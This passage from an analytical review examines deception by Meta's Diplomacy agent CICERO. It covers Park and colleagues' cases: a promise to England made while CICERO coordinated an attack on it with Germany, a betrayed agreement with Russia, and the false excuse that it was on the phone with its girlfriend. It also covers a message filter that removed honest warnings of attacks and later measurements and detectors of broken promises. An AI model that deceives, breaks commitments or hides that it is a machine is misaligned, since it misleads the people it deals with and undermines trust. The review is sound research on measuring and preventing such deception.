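Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, judge the filter more harshly. They propose four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. They use CICERO as one of eight test cases and name value-based filtering as its deceptive mechanism. They write that when CICERO's plan is hostile, the filter rejects the messages that would disclose it, leaving messages that look cooperative.

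Under their definition, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision or action, the other accepts something false, and the first does not itself act as though it were true. True statements and strategic omissions can both meet these conditions. In the Venice example, Italy accepts that Austria will leave Venice alone, while Austria's orders assume the opposite. It is more debatable whether CICERO caused this intentionally, but it did select its messages by their predicted effect on Italy's orders, which is close to what the definition requires.

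Starace and colleagues place CICERO at the second level, moderate risk. It scores two out of four on each of their five measures:

- *Ethical principles affected:* players could not make fully informed decisions about CICERO's plans, or about whether they were dealing with a person.
- *Severity:* the direct harm was limited to lost games and misplaced trust.
- *Reversibility:* the results ended with each game.
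- *Scale:* CICERO met 82 opponents, but others could use the method in other kinds of conversation.
- *Vulnerability:* the opponents were ordinary adults in a recreational league, not a group that needed special protection.

They rate an AI that bluffs at Liar's Poker one level lower, because it can only make bids within the game's rules. CICERO wrote free text, and an agent that withholds information in free text could be adapted for fraud. Their second level calls for restricting access to the code and omitting implementation details from publications, but Meta released CICERO's code publicly.

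Parts of this assessment are too strong. The filter did not reject every message that disclosed an attack, and the messages it kept did not have to contradict the plan. Starace and colleagues also repeat the mistaken claim that Meta trained the dialogue model on a truthful subset of the data. They count two deceptions, but one of them, hiding CICERO's identity, was a decision by Meta's researchers and unrelated to the filter.

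They are too lenient on Meta in another respect. They write that Meta neither aimed at the deception nor anticipated it, and that it emerged from negotiating in a game where disclosure puts a player at a disadvantage. Meta may not have thought of the result as deception, but it did intend the concealment. The team considered it a problem that CICERO honestly disclosed its attacks, wrote a filter to reduce this, and asked experts whether the remaining messages were better. In their supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues also warned that similar technology could be used to manipulate people and cheat them out of money, but they considered the danger in their own work limited to plans in a board game.

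The filter is therefore harder to defend than discretion in general. Meta could have let CICERO keep an attack secret while stopping it from sending friendly messages to the player it was about to attack. That would have ruled out the promise about Bulgaria in the Venice example but still allowed CICERO to stay silent. But opponents who noticed the pattern could have treated every silence as a warning.

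## Broken promises and false statements in recorded games

Meta released records of games from the CICERO experiment along with its code, so outsiders could look for cases where CICERO had misled players. Park and colleagues did this for their survey, which circulated in 2023 and appeared in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. They say they found numerous examples of deception that Meta's paper had not reported, and they describe four cases.

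The promise to defend England and the separate agreement with England both appear in the record of one game, number 438141. The evidence for the broken agreement with Russia is a tweet by Haydn Belfield, and the evidence for the claim about a phone call is a tweet by Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's developers.

### The promise to defend the North Sea

In game 438141, CICERO played France. England and Germany were human players, according to The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article by members of the survey team. CICERO suggested to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which belonged to England, and Germany agreed to do it. CICERO then promised to help England against any invasion there. After England accepted, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack and also remarked, "England thinks I'm supporting him."

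France's promise to support England in the North Sea could decide the battle there. With French support, a single German fleet could drive out a single English one, but if France supported England instead, the attack would fail. To keep its promise, France had to order the support before it knew whether an attack was coming. If England counted on this support, it might send its other fleets elsewhere.

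Park and colleagues end their account with the message to Germany and leave out the orders that followed, so it shows CICERO telling two players incompatible things but doesn't show the order that broke the promise. They add that CICERO won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, and that repeated deception helped it win. The deception may have helped, but the margin isn't evidence of that, because CICERO averaged twice its opponents' score across the whole league.

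England had little chance of discovering the plan because it could see the fleets on the board but not the messages between France and Germany. It could have guarded the North Sea with a second fleet, or asked France again just before the deadline. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a commentary on the agent's play, argues that anyone who knew how CICERO worked could have exploited it by checking in every turn, because it readily went back on its word but did not mislead on purpose. England had no reason to try this, since Meta had not told players which games included CICERO.

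If CICERO still planned to help Germany when it wrote to England, the intent-correspondence filter should have blocked the promise. But the filter missed about a third of the contradictions in Meta's own test, and it was weakest on surprising plans. The nonsense classifiers had little to detect, because offering support to a neighbour is normal. The value filter probably favored the promise, since England was more likely to leave the North Sea exposed if it trusted France.

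### One false promise or two changes of plan

CICERO's defenders generally explain cases like this by saying that the planner could choose a new action after every message, so a promise could be sincere when CICERO sent it but no longer match its plan a minute later. A commenter in *Meta AI announces Cicero*, a discussion on LessWrong, wrote that CICERO had a strong bias towards turning its plans into honest messages, but that the search that produced those plans could later produce different ones.

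In a summary on the Alignment Forum, Park, Goldstein and colleagues reply that this cannot explain the North Sea case. CICERO approached Germany first, and made its promise to England only after it and Germany had agreed to attack. It did not ally with England and then receive a better offer from Germany.

The order of events rules out the simplest version of the defense, but a more complicated version is still possible. CICERO could have planned an attack when it wrote to Germany, switched to defending England before it wrote to England, and then switched back.

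| Message | CICERO's plan if the promise was false | CICERO's plan if every message was sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea | Attack | Attack |
| Promises England to defend the North Sea | Attack | Defend |
| Tells Germany that they are ready | Attack | Attack |

Two reversals that both happen to match the player CICERO is writing to would be quite a coincidence, but Park and colleagues were looking for striking cases, and a search through many games will turn up some coincidences. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each reversal had a 10% chance and both together had a 1% chance. If on 300 occasions CICERO wrote to a player it had just agreed to attack, about three of those conversations would look like this one. Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, which is enough for rare events to occur.

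However, a false promise can be explained without a coincidence. Meta's test suggests that about one message per game contradicted CICERO's plan and was still sent. That would be roughly 40 messages over the league, and the promise to England may have been one of them.

The dialogue model's input is another reason to suspect this. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, when the model wrote to one player, it could draw on CICERO's conversations with all six. It had therefore learned from many human players who arranged an attack with one neighbour and then reassured the victim. When CICERO wrote to England, its input included the agreement with Germany, and human players in that position had often sent a friendly message. The intent was supposed to override this tendency but did not always do so.

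The same feature explains the remark about what England thought. The promise to England was in the model's input, so the model could write the remark without any part of CICERO needing to keep a record of England's beliefs.

The promise was probably insincere, as Park and colleagues believe. Their phrase "premeditated deception" goes further, implying that CICERO chose the promise in advance as a way to make the attack succeed. Nothing in the published design did that; the planner chose orders but did not plan a series of messages. In The Conversation's account, which goes further still, CICERO approaches Germany with a plan to trick England. In the more detailed summary by the survey team for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, CICERO first proposes to Germany only that one of them should invade. Secret attacks are an ordinary part of Diplomacy, so the first sign of a trick is CICERO's later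 remark to Germany.

That remark would count against CICERO even if the promise had been sincere. By then, CICERO was telling Germany that England held a belief that was no longer true, and it was preparing an attack that depended on England still believing it. It could have written to England again, but no rule required it to.

### What the game records can settle

The game records can show what CICERO wrote, to whom and in what sequence, and whether it submitted the orders it had promised. Judging whether a promise was sincere also requires knowing the intent that CICERO used to write it, but Park and colleagues base their argument on the messages alone.

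Even the conversations are incomplete. Meta released only those with players who had consented, according to *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, ALLAN-DIP's copy of the code release. Park and colleagues' reference for game 438141 lists CICERO's dialogue with England, Germany and Russia, but not with Austria, Italy or Turkey. A message from one of those three could have changed CICERO's plan without appearing in the published record.

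Researchers could get closer to an answer by replaying the game. The release includes the trained models, so someone could give CICERO the same board and conversations up to the promise and run the planner many times. The sincere reading would be quite plausible if CICERO chose to defend England in half of the runs, but the promise was almost certainly false if it did so in only one run out of a thousand. Some conversations are missing, so the result would be approximate, but it would still be better evidence than the text. Michael Chen, a co-author of the survey, ran experiments on CICERO for the project, but the survey's discussion of the agent includes no such replay.

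### The demilitarized zone

Park and colleagues' other example from game 438141 is easier to defend. CICERO, playing as France, agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, which both would keep free of units. It then quickly proposed to Germany that France and Germany attack England.

Here the promise came first, so a change of plan is a natural explanation. The agreement may have matched CICERO's orders when it wrote to England, and the planner may then have found a better move. Park and colleagues reasonably call this betrayal rather than premeditated deception. They do not say whether France then entered the zone, so the example shows a proposal to break the agreement but not an actual breach.

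England could not see this proposal either. It had reason to rely on the agreement for several turns, but CICERO's intents did not cover enough future turns to represent a lasting commitment.

None of the message filters could have caught the problem, because they would accept the agreement if it fit the plan at the time and the proposal to Germany if it fit the new plan. The only safeguard was the planner's small penalty for actions that looked unlikely after such a conversation.

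### The attack on Russia

CICERO, playing Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia and later attacked. The Russian player asked why, and added that Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. CICERO answered, "To be honest, I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey," and said it had expected Russia to then stab Austria, which is Diplomacy slang for betraying an ally.

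In this answer, Austria blames Russia for a betrayal that had not happened. Russia knew whether it had been planning an attack, but it could not check whether Austria had feared one. CICERO's planner did forecast Russia's moves and might have rated an attack as likely, so the answer may have been accurate, but only by chance, because the dialogue model had to invent its explanations.

The agreement and the explanation got past different safeguards. As with the demilitarized zone, only the planner's penalty discouraged CICERO from breaking the agreement. The closest safeguard for the explanation was the nonsense classifier, which Meta had trained on badly explained moves. It could catch an explanation that made no sense on the board, but it was not built to catch a sensible one unrelated to the planner's calculation.

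It is unclear which game this was, and the answer could change how bad the attack looks. Meta published a video of a demonstration game in which one human, playing Russia, faced six copies of CICERO. In that game, Russia and Austria agreed to keep Galicia, the region between them, empty. A commenter in *Meta AI announces Cicero* points out that Austria promises this at 26:12 and moves an army into Galicia at 27:03. Park and colleagues describe a case with the same countries and type of agreement, but they do not say it came from the video.

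If it did, Russia may have broken the agreement first. *On the Diplomacy AI* calls Russia's own move into Galicia a serious mistake that probably started the war, though it allows that Austria might have attacked anyway. Russia moved because Austria had not replied to its messages that turn, and it took the silence as a sign of a coming attack. The commentary treats CICERO's silence as a bug and says the agent had no reason to stop talking, whatever its plans. Markus Zijlstra's later account of CICERO going quiet before a betrayal suggests that Russia's suspicion was at least reasonable.

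The setting would also matter, because the human in the video, unlike the players in the league, knew that the other players were bots. A member of Meta's team has since objected to judging the agent by this game, which was only meant to demonstrate how it played. That is a good reason not to use the game to measure CICERO's strength, but a weaker reason to ignore a broken promise, since the same planner and dialogue model produced it.

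### The phone call

The simplest case is a false statement about CICERO's own absence, not its orders. CICERO was playing France when its servers failed for ten minutes. In an exchange that Dinan later posted with the comment "lol", a human player asked CICERO where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

No change of plan could make this statement true. A phone call is a believable reason for a ten-minute absence, and the other player could not have known that the statement was false without knowing that France was a machine, which the lie also helped to hide.

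Meta relied on a list of blocked words to prevent chat about personal life, but the message evidently got past both the list and the nonsense classifiers. The intent-correspondence filter had nothing to compare, because the message was not about moves.

Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped CICERO by making the other player trust it more, which is possible. In an appendix, they also explain the message by saying that CICERO wanted to win and built up trust to do so. Imitation is a better explanation. People who return after an absence often give this kind of excuse, and the dialogue model had learned to write what people write. The value filter might have removed the excuse if it had seemed likely to lose CICERO points, but CICERO did not need a strategic reason to produce it.

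Park and colleagues called this a "bald-faced" lie in the preprint. The journal version, as quoted in PeerJ, refers to "outright falsehoods". The later wording fits better because it describes the statement without implying anything about what CICERO believed.

### Deceiving without a goal of deceiving

No component of CICERO had the task of deceiving, and its planner could not give the dialogue model a false plan to describe. This is the best part of Meta's defense, and it distinguishes CICERO from an agent that works out which lie would be most useful and tells it.

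This does not show that the whole system was honest. Another commenter in *Meta AI announces Cicero* argues that honesty, like security, is a property of a system and not of its parts, so honest components can together produce deceptive behavior. The commenter tentatively suggests that CICERO might have learned to value statements that later create opportunities for betrayal. That mechanism is unlikely, because the value function learned from games without dialogue, but the general point holds. A planner that drops promises with little penalty, a language model that imitates human reassurance and a filter that removes warnings that would hurt CICERO's position can together mislead a player, even if none of them internally represents a lie.

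Park and colleagues would still count this as deception, since their definition does not require intent. Whether CICERO intended to deceive England would have made no difference to the outcome on the board, but it matters to a developer because the remedies differ. CICERO had no goal of deceiving that a developer could remove. A record of its promises, or a rule that it must warn an ally when its plan changes, might have helped.

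### Meta's response

Meta did not dispute the findings when the survey appeared in *Patterns*. In a statement to the news agency AFP, carried by the Taipei Times (2024), the company called CICERO "purely a research project" whose models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy". It said it had no plans to use the research or lessons from it in its products.

This statement addresses only the question of risk. Meta was entitled to point out that a board-game agent that breaks promises is not a danger to the public. But Park and colleagues had also accused the company of making a false claim about honesty, and in its statement Meta neither defended nor withdrew that claim. Nor did it repeat its researchers' 2022 explanation that plans can change. The assurance about products also covers only Meta, and on its project page the company invites other developers to download the code, request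 the models and "build responsibly upon our work".

### Cases picked by hand

Park and his colleagues already doubted the claim they set out to test. Park told Courthouse News that it seemed "very suspicious" for an agent that did so well against humans to be largely honest. Mike Lewis had stated that all of CICERO's messages matched its current plans, and looking for counterexamples was a reasonable way to test that, since one clear case would refute it. The promise to England is such a case if it was insincere.

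The cases don't show how often CICERO misled people. Bakhtin and colleagues claimed only that its dialogue was "largely" honest, and four examples are compatible with that, given more than 5,000 messages in the league alone. Park and colleagues write that CICERO "systematically betrayed its allies" and showed a clear pattern of failing to keep its commitments. To support this, they would have needed to count the promises CICERO kept as well as those it broke, and compare the result with the record of human players in the same position. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who studied two dozen new games between CICERO and humans, had nearly the opposite impression and list deception among the things the agent did poorly.

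## How often CICERO broke its word

Park and colleagues had only hand-picked cases, but in 2024 Wongkamjan and colleagues made the main independent measurement of how often CICERO broke its promises. They ran 24 new games, each with people playing against several copies of CICERO, and compared every player's messages with their later moves.

### Playing against known bots

Each game had two to four human players. Across all the games, humans filled 69 seats and CICERO filled the other 99. The researchers recruited the humans from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Games usually ended after 14 movement turns. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in Meta's league. Unlike the league players, they knew from the start that they were facing a computer, but not which opponents it controlled.

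The humans marked every message they sent as truth, lie or neutral, and every message they received as truth or lie. They could mark anything that felt deceptive as a lie, including hedging about an alliance. The researchers collected 27,665 messages, 20,270 from CICERO and 7,395 from humans.

CICERO couldn't mark its own lies, so comparing it with the humans required a measure that worked for both.

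### Turning a promise into an order

The researchers used Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that reduces a sentence to who does what to whom. If Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak and agrees to move to Sweden, the notation can represent this as an order for that fleet. They trained a parser to translate messages into this notation, using sentences that people had annotated by hand. Before this training, the parser's output scored 22.8 out of 100 for overlap with the human annotations. The final version scored 66.6, partly because the researchers gave it the names of the sender and recipient and replaced pronouns with country names.

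They then defined a broken commitment as follows:

BC(a, A) = 1 if a ∉ A, and 0 otherwise

Here a is an order that a player commits to in a message, and A is the full set of orders the player submits at the end of the turn. The commitment is broken if a is not in A. Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as a commitment.

The formula counts a planned lie, a late change of mind and a typing mistake as 1, so it measures whether players kept their promises but not whether they meant them. The researchers recorded CICERO's plan at the start of each turn, but they used it to measure persuasion.

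### The results

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to humans | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| CICERO to other copies of CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| Humans to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Humans to other humans | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Per message, humans broke commitments to CICERO 1.6 times as often as CICERO broke commitments to them, and broke commitments to each other twice as often. Chance would rarely produce gaps this large if every message were independent. But the messages came from only 24 games, and one treacherous player could account for several broken commitments, so the evidence is weaker than the number of messages suggests.

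CICERO also sent more messages than humans did, an average of 205 per seat compared with 107, and every harmless message lowers the rate. Per seat, CICERO broke 1.3 detected commitments per game and humans broke 1.4.

### Half of the detections were wrong

To test the detector, the researchers compared its results with expert judgments of 4,792 messages. The detector flagged 39 messages, and the experts agreed on 20 of those, a precision of 0.51. The experts also found eight that the detector missed, so its recall was 20 out of 28, or 0.71.

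Many false alarms came from the parser. In one exchange, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed to do so if it lost Serbia. The parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia, which Italy didn't do. Short replies like "Sure" could also make the parser output moves that nobody had mentioned.

If the same error rates apply to CICERO's messages to humans, about 27 of the 53 detections were real broken commitments. Those 27 would be 71% of the true total, so the total would be about 38, or 0.55% of the messages. Because the test had so few cases, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 52.

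Even that range may be too narrow, because the test mixed messages from humans and from CICERO and gave no separate error rates. If the detector was equally accurate for both, correcting for its errors lowers all the rates by the same proportion and CICERO's remains lower, but otherwise the gap could shrink or grow. For example, CICERO's rate would equal that of the humans who wrote to it if the true number of broken commitments was 90% of the detected number for CICERO and 56% for the humans. The experts were also judging whether a message was a lie, which is not quite what the detector is meant to identify.

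A smaller set of expert judgments partly checks this without relying on the parser. In a sample from four games, the experts considered 16 of 1,611 human messages (1.0%) to be lies. If these messages were part of the larger test, as seems likely, CICERO sent the other 12 lies in 3,181 messages (0.4%). This also favors CICERO, but both counts of lies are very small.

The human senders had marked 75 of the same 1,611 messages as lies, but only three of those were among the experts' 16. The senders had not marked the other 13 as lies. In one case from the study, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked its answer as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. Some players may have marked their messages carelessly, but others probably meant their promises when they made them but later dropped them, which is also how Meta's team explained CICERO's behavior.

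### Messages are not promises

The 0.76% rate is the share of CICERO's messages to humans that contained a promise it broke. Most messages in Diplomacy don't promise a particular order, so the share of promises it broke is higher. If one in ten of its messages to humans contained such a promise, CICERO broke 7.6% of its promises. If only one in twenty did, it broke about 15%. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report how many commitments their parser found, so the share is unknown. Their rate also can't be compared with those in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which gives the share of promises that newer language models broke.

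The comparison with humans has the same problem. If CICERO's messages contained half as many promises as human messages, both would have broken a similar share. There are conflicting hints about how often CICERO made promises. The researchers call its communication "more transactional" than that of top human players, which suggests it often discussed specific moves. But Jonathan May, one of the researchers, described its communication as empty, which suggests it made few promises. "What it's saying is things a Diplomacy player has said before," he says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a news article from his university.

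### What the detector missed

The detector looked only for orders and checked no further back than the previous message, so it missed broken alliances and broken agreements that players had reached gradually. In one long conversation, France and Germany agreed to keep their border free of units and to work together against England. Germany then planned to move into the Ruhr, which is on that border. No single message contained a promised order that the detector could compare with Germany's planned move.

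If CICERO stopped writing to a player before attacking, as Markus Zijlstra recalled, the attack would not count toward its rate of broken commitments, because the detector would have no messages to parse.

The detector also misses false excuses. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues used CICERO to suggest moves and messages to human players. In one of their twelve games, Italy captured Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked about the unexpected attack. CICERO suggested that Italy reply, "I thought you were lying." Gu and colleagues describe this as feigning ignorance. Italy's player ignored the advice and asked Turkey for help instead. If CICERO had been playing Italy, it could have sent that reply, and the detector would have found no broken commitment.

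The detector also missed human lies. Players marked 318 of their own messages as lies, more than three times the 98 broken commitments the detector found among human messages. There is no equivalent figure for CICERO. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans were more deceptive, but their evidence supports this only for promises about orders. Nobody measured how often CICERO misled people in other ways, so it may have done so more or less often than humans did.

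### Why players suspected CICERO more

Players suspected that 1,005 of the 6,960 messages they received from CICERO (14.4%) were lies, compared with 162 of the 2,276 they received from other humans (7.1%). They suspected 19 lies from CICERO for every broken commitment that the detector found in its messages to humans.

Most of these suspicions were probably wrong, because the players were bad at spotting lies. They suspected five of the 45 messages that other humans sent them and marked as lies, along with 157 human messages that the senders had not marked. In an expert-labelled sample of 1,868 messages that humans received, players suspected 289, including five of the 12 that the experts considered lies. That was somewhat better than random guessing, but nearly all of the suspicions were false alarms.

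The players were also more willing to deceive CICERO than each other. They marked 273 of the messages they sent it as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% for lies to CICERO and 0.6% for lies to other humans, but they divided both counts by all the messages that humans sent. Humans wrote to CICERO more than twice as often as to each other, so this exaggerates the gap. Divided by the messages that humans sent to each group, the rates are 5.3% and 2.0%. The researchers suggest that players expected CICERO not to hold a grudge.

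Players had a fairly good idea of who the bots were. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored their guesses with a measure that combines how many bots they found with how often they were right, where 1 is perfect. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. In 42 survey responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, while 17% said the same of the AI players. Humans changed their moves in response to 10.9% of CICERO's attempts to persuade them, compared with 21.1% of attempts by other humans.

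These results show that players trusted CICERO less, but not why. One possible reason is that it wrote nonsense. May told USC Viterbi that CICERO's messages over a whole game were "garbage" and did not reflect what it was doing. The study's figures don't support a claim that strong, but a player who gets a confused or contradictory message may well take it for a lie. Players may also have noticed real deception that the detector missed, such as a false excuse or an alliance that CICERO quietly abandoned.

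Knowing that an opponent might be a machine could have mattered too. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent as "Human" or "AI", although all were human. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. When players labelled as human faced one opponent with each label, their first proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the supposed human and 2.4 to the supposed AI.

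The label alone made people less generous, since the two groups differed in nothing else. But Godazgar and colleagues measured offers and earnings, not suspicions of lying, and their players read the label on the screen, while CICERO's opponents had to guess whether they were playing a bot. The experiment makes it plausible that prejudice against bots is part of the explanation, but it doesn't show how large a part.

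CICERO's success may be another reason. It won 20 of the 24 games, and a player who keeps losing territory to a neighbour has grounds to doubt that neighbour's friendly messages, even when they are honest.

Wongkamjan and colleagues collected data that could help separate these explanations, but they don't report whether players suspected CICERO less while they believed it was human, or whether players suspected humans more after mistaking them for bots.

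The distrust doesn't seem to have hurt CICERO's results much. The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of CICERO, in which three of the seven could send messages. The most successful kind of communication, limited to messages about game actions, gained only 0.2 supply centers more than random messages from old games, a difference that chance could explain. Playing France instead of Russia made a difference of 2.8 centers. Bots may react to messages very differently from people, but CICERO's record against humans also suggests that it could win without their trust.

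### How often a player would notice

A typical human in these games faced about four copies of CICERO. The detector flagged 0.77 broken commitments from those copies to that human per game, or about 0.55 after the rough correction for its errors. Before that correction, a single copy of CICERO broke its word to a given human about once in five games, compared with about once in four for a human opponent. CICERO's rate is still slightly lower, but the gap is much smaller than in the rates per message.

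The league had only one CICERO per game. If CICERO broke commitments there at the same rate per message, its 5,277 messages would have included about 40 detectable cases, or about one per game, spread among six opponents. The real number could have been quite different under the league's conditions. But someone who played CICERO regularly should have expected it to break a specific promise eventually, much as a human would.

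## Later methods for detecting and preventing broken promises

CICERO had no mechanism for tracking its promises, and breaking one did it very little harm. Researchers have since studied both problems, but mostly with other agents, so a developer would have to adapt their methods.

### Agreements without free language

Two weeks after Meta announced CICERO, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a study of broken agreements in Diplomacy, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022). The team took agents that played without talking and gave them a way to make deals. The agents exchanged formal proposals rather than sentences. Each proposal listed which actions each side could take on the next turn, so it was always clear what an agent had promised.

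The team tried two sets of rules for reaching a deal:

- *Mutual Proposal* allows only a peace agreement. Neither player may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center that the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The agreement takes effect if both players propose it.
- *Propose-Choose* lets each player offer every other player one deal, which fixes all of both sides' orders for the turn. Each player then picks one of the deals that involve them, and a deal takes effect if both sides pick it.

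To decide what to offer, an agent simulated the next turn with and without a deal. Under Propose-Choose, it looked for deals with a high value of

(v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two players' chances of winning with the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their chances without it. The product is small if either side gains little, so the formula favors deals that both have a reason to accept. CICERO's rule for choosing what to ask of an ally had no term for the ally's gain.

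At first, the agents could not break their agreements because the program removed every action that would do so. Agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace agreements.

### Breaking agreements and punishing it

The team then let some agents break their deals. A *Simple Deviator* accepted deals but chose its actions as if it had made none. A *Conditional Deviator* assumed that its partner would keep the deal, compared its best action that kept the deal with its best action that broke it, and played whichever was worth more. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

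CICERO's planner resembled a Conditional Deviator. It also broke a promise when the gain was large enough, and its λ term set that threshold very low.

Kramár and colleagues tested two defenses. A *Binary Negotiator* refused all further deals with a player who had broken one with it. A *Sanctioning Agent* also tried to hurt that player. After player j broke a deal with player i, player i chose actions with a high value of

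Vᵢ − α × Vⱼ

where V is a player's chance of winning. The team set α to 1, so lowering the deviator's chance by one percentage point was worth as much to the Sanctioning Agent as raising its own by one. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than they did.

A cleverer agent, the *Learned Deviator*, could still gain a little by breaking agreements. It kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the players who might retaliate were weak enough. The team tuned both thresholds in games against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and won 1.7% more often than its opponents. With Propose-Choose deals, it kept 99.7% and won 1.0% more often.

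This agent kept its word because betrayal rarely benefited it. It first broke a peace agreement on turn 82 on average, in games averaging 101 turns, and it won 53.1% of the games in which it broke one. Punishment deters an agent only while its victims have the time and strength to punish it. CICERO's league games ended after 1908, so nobody could have retaliated on the board for a betrayal on the last turn.

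Punishment also sets back the players who carry it out, and Kramár and colleagues found that a group of Sanctioning Agents was not completely stable, because agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start breaking deals themselves. The agents made exact, one-turn agreements, so they did not have to work out whether a friendly message was a promise, as CICERO's opponents did.

### Spotting an offer that is too good to be true

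CICERO had no explicit way to detect other players' lies, but in 2025 Wongkamjan and colleagues used its value function to build a lie detector called CTRL-D. A parser first turns a message into proposed orders, using the notation from their 2024 study. The value function then estimates what each player would gain or lose if the sender kept the deal or broke it.

In their example, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia against Turkey. Italy's unit is in Trieste, and its alternative is to attack Vienna. The detector calculates three values:

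| Measure | Meaning in the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's gain from helping instead of attacking Vienna, if Austria keeps its word | 0.054 |
| Switch | Italy's loss if it helps and Austria attacks Trieste instead of holding | 0.102 |
| Edge | Austria's gain from Italy helping instead of attacking Vienna, if Austria attacks Trieste | 0.011 |

All three numbers are positive, so the offer would tempt Italy, hurt it if Austria was lying, and reward Austria for the lie. A small neural network combines these numbers with a summary of the message's wording from the language model BERT and estimates the probability that the message is deceptive.

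The researchers trained this network on messages from the 2020 games in which players had marked their own lies. They tested it on 1,000 other messages from those games, including 80 lies. In the table, precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1, asked whether the message was deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
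| Llama 3.1, comparing the offer with CICERO's predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| The 2020 study's detector | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| The players who received the messages | 25.2% | 20.3% |

CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. With so few cases, its true precision could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Llama caught more than twice as many lies when asked directly, but it also wrongly flagged 412 honest messages. The Llama model had only 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well stronger language models would do.

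Most of the lies that CTRL-D missed contained no proposal for it to evaluate. In another 20, the parser had made a mistake, and correcting these mistakes by hand raised the recall to 30.0%. Even among messages that explicitly proposed moves, which CTRL-D was best suited to judge, it missed more than half of the lies, with a recall of 41.3%.

The researchers also ran CTRL-D on Meta's collection of games from webDiplomacy.net, where nobody had marked the lies. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and reviewers who compared the flagged promises with the senders' final orders agreed with 72.7% of its decisions. This test can't separate lies from honest changes of plan. The researchers have not yet tested whether warnings from CTRL-D would help people during a game.

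Developers could also apply these calculations to CICERO's own proposals, although nobody has tested this. It would be easier than judging another player's messages, because CICERO's plan would already be known. It might also expose a conflict with the value filter. Edge measures how much the sender gains if the recipient follows a proposal, given the sender's real plan. The value filter favored messages expected to bring CICERO this kind of gain, which CTRL-D treats as a warning sign.

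### Counting the promises that language models break

*Democratizing Diplomacy* presents software that lets general language models play the full game without special training. It also measures how reliably four of these models kept their promises. Each model played eight games, always as France.

One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages and sorted any promises into four types. If it found several possible promises, the researchers used the one it was most confident about. A second copy then compared the promise with France's next orders and judged whether France had kept it. These are the shares of promises that the judge considered broken:

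| Model | Non-aggression or protection | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks nearly twice as often as Gemini, but this explains little of the difference. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each type at its own rate, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

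The researchers suggest that the models break the promises that would limit them most, but some of the broken promises were probably simple mistakes. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correctly written order. In the researchers' benchmark games, 6% to 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders.

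These shares of promises can't be compared with CICERO's 0.76% from the 2024 study, which is a share of all its messages to humans. The GPT-4o judges also used a much broader definition of a promise than the 2024 detector. They counted conditional promises and phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should...", and treated support for someone else's attack as a possible breach.

The judgments were also fairly uncertain. When the researchers ran GPT-4o at three settings on 50 messages, its judgments matched 84% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, this gives a kappa of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

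### Promise-keeping in newer experiments

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied people and language models in a game similar to Risk. Four players with secret goals fight over a map. They can negotiate in private, but the rules don't enforce their deals. In 82 games, one person played against three AI opponents. The researchers then ran AI-only games from the same starting positions.

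The human players kept 65.4% of their agreements. A mixed group of six language models kept 70.2%, a difference that chance could explain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%. But Gemini also sent a deceptive message more often, in 31.2% of its negotiations compared with 20.2% for the mixed group. The researchers identified deceptive messages from the agents' written private reasons, which they did not have for the humans.

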